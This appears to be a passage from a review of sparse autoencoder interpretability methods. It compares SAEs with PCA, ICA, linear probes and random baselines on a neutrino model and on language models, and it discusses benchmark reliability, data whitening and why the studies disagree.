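Physics data suit these comparisons because researchers can measure or simulate many of the quantities a network might represent. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The network summarises each event in 256 numbers. They trained an SAE with 1,024 units on these summaries, and it explained 99.4% of their variance with an average of 16 active units.

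With 1,024 units, some will match a physical quantity by chance. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore required a unit to predict the quantity on new events, and to keep doing so when they compared only events with similar pulse counts, total charge and direction. Their best unit in the final layer responded to bright events with little noise and separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after matching. They repeated the analysis on four SAEs trained from different random starts. The bright-event unit had a counterpart in all four and passed the tests in three, but a unit for noisy events passed in only one.

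PCA's tenth component showed a similar pattern of brightness and noise, with clean and noisy events at opposite ends, while the SAE gave them separate units. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the pattern is present in the network's activity and is not specific to SAEs. The separation is a weaker point in the SAE's favour than it seems, because splitting the PCA component into its positive and negative sides, as Liu and Han did with ICA, would also give two units.

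A linear probe, a classifier trained with labels on all 256 numbers, predicted the size of the network's error in reconstructing a neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925. No single SAE unit passed the tests for this quantity. Probes also explained 46% to 65% of the variance in measures of whether an event was compact or elongated, and again no unit passed. The comparison favours the probe, which is trained on the labels and can combine every dimension. Still, the results show that an SAE can rebuild activity almost perfectly without giving each quantity in it a unit of its own.

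A unit that matches a physical quantity may not affect the network's answer. Removing the bright-event unit changed the error in direction by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated units. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the output by 56 degrees.

### Scores of random features

The random SAE on satellite data follows a test that Korznikov and colleagues designed for language models. They compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose encoder filters or basis functions were fixed at random values, or whose basis functions could move only slightly from a random start. The table shows their main scores for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It also shows the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable between two single runs of the same test, based on another SAE for that layer.

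| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.004 |

The 0.03 lead on descriptions is probably real but small, and the 0.03 lead on probing is within the noise. On causal editing, the partly random version was slightly ahead, by more than the test's own noise, but Chanin's thresholds do not include variation from retraining the SAE.

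These scores belong to the version that could still learn a little. The strictly random versions did clearly worse on some tests. A trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, the version that could learn a little 79%, and the strictly random versions 58% to 60%. On causal editing, where a feature with no effect scores 0.5, fixed random basis functions scored 0.57 to 0.62 and trained ones 0.72 to 0.74. With fixed random filters, only about 30% of units had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. Sparse probing was the exception, because an SAE with fixed random basis functions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With 73,728 units, some match almost any concept by chance.

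Learning therefore adds something, though much less than the high scores of trained SAEs suggest. Korznikov and colleagues reach a similar view, and call their results a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. On their artificial data, which had 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features, trained SAEs still recovered more features than PCA or ICA could. Three types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and a fourth, which keeps a fixed number of units active for each input, recovered 43%. PCA or ICA could recover no more than 3%, because each has at most 100 components.

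*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tests SAEs on language models with random weights. According to Benson and colleagues, these SAEs score about as well as SAEs on trained models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report this similarity in several of the settings tested. This is probably because a network with random weights still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find units that respond to single words, which are easy to describe. A high description score can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

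Chanin audited some of these tests by training 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Scores from sparse probing with one unit had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely an SAE's basis functions matched the true directions, so this test does reflect feature quality. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, then checks whether removing units can stop the classifier from confusing them. This test ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using it or the selective damage test, on which ICA did well.

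The most reliable test was a larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5. Even that test separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. Chanin could not audit description scores on artificial data, because the features in that data have no verbal meaning.

### Whitening before training an SAE

Olshausen and Field whitened their images before sparse coding, and ICA usually starts from whitened data, but most sparse autoencoder (SAE) training skips this step. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whether whitening helps language-model SAEs.

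Without whitening, a search for filters with small absolute outputs can favor weak outputs over sparse ones. For two pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, filters of length one give a standard deviation of 0.32 for the difference of the pixels and 1.38 for their sum. If the pixels are Gaussian, neither output is sparse, but the average absolute output is 0.25 for the difference and 1.10 for the sum. The search therefore picks the difference because its variance is lower. After whitening, every filter of length one has an output variance of 1. The average absolute output then depends only on the shape of the distribution, and is 0.80 for a Gaussian and 0.71 for a Laplace distribution. Sarawatula and Klindt found the same in a simulation with two sparse sources, where they tried every pair of filter angles. The filters with the smallest outputs matched the true sources only when the data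 were whitened.

Sarawatula and Klindt then trained SAEs on the activity of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without PCA whitening. The ReLU SAEs had a sparseness penalty, while the Top-K SAEs kept only the K most active units. The table gives averages over both models and several settings.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one unit | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
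| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective damage | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The probing gain of about 0.055 is the best-supported result because it appears in both types of SAE and exceeds Chanin's threshold for single runs. In exchange, explained variance falls by about 0.04, and the language model is slightly less accurate when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. The large gains on the last two tests, including a 372% increase in selective damage, occur only for ReLU SAEs and start from low values. Chanin also advises against using either test.

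Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as important ones, which would explain the worse reconstruction. Their setup does not exactly match the image work, however, because Olshausen and Field measured squared error on the whitened images. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before computing the error, so high-variance directions still count most in it. Their whitening instead changes the encoder's input and the scale on which the penalty acts.

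### Sources of disagreement

The studies agree that ICA beats PCA on both descriptions and probing in language models, and that ICA's filters on image patches resemble simple cells more closely than PCA's do. They also agree that trained SAEs reconstruct activity better than versions with random parts, and that a classifier with labels and access to the full activity usually finds a known concept better than a single unit does.

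The clearest conflict is over ICA. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found that SAE units scored higher than ICA units in the early layers, but Liu and Han (2026) found that ICA did about as well as SAEs. The ICA fitting procedure improved between the two studies, but the models and tests also changed. Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions of randomly chosen units one by one, which favors a set in which most units are easy to describe. Liu and Han scored only the best few units for each concept, so a set could do well even if most of its units were hard to interpret. Scoring the improved ICA with the 2023 method would show how much of the change comes from the fitting procedure.

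Random directions also did badly in 2023 and well in 2026, because the two studies tested different models. Cunningham and colleagues used random directions alone, each active on roughly half of all inputs. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE to select among 73,728 random basis functions. The learned selection and the large number of units therefore probably account for much of an SAE's score. Keeping only the strongest outputs of PCA or ICA was not enough to match the SAE in 2023, so sparseness without a trained encoder is not enough.

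A comparison of PCA with one public SAE may not hold for another, because SAEs from different collections can give different results on the same language model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied units that respond to a single word. Removing such a unit significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 layers tested. With one collection, however, the word returned to near its original rank in the model's predictions in 96% to 98% of cases, which suggests that other units carried the same information.

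Baselines also differ in strength between studies. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe studies in which SAE classifiers beat classifiers that used only the activity on the last token of a text. The SAE's advantage shrank when other researchers gave the baseline a better way to combine all the tokens. Another study compared methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. A simple direction computed from labelled examples scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be the cause of the gap.

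An SAE's reconstruction error puts it at a disadvantage in editing tests. To correct for this, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the decoded change to the original activity, h + D(z′ − z), where h is the activity, D holds the basis functions, and z and z′ are the codes before and after the edit. This removes the part of the change in output that the error causes.
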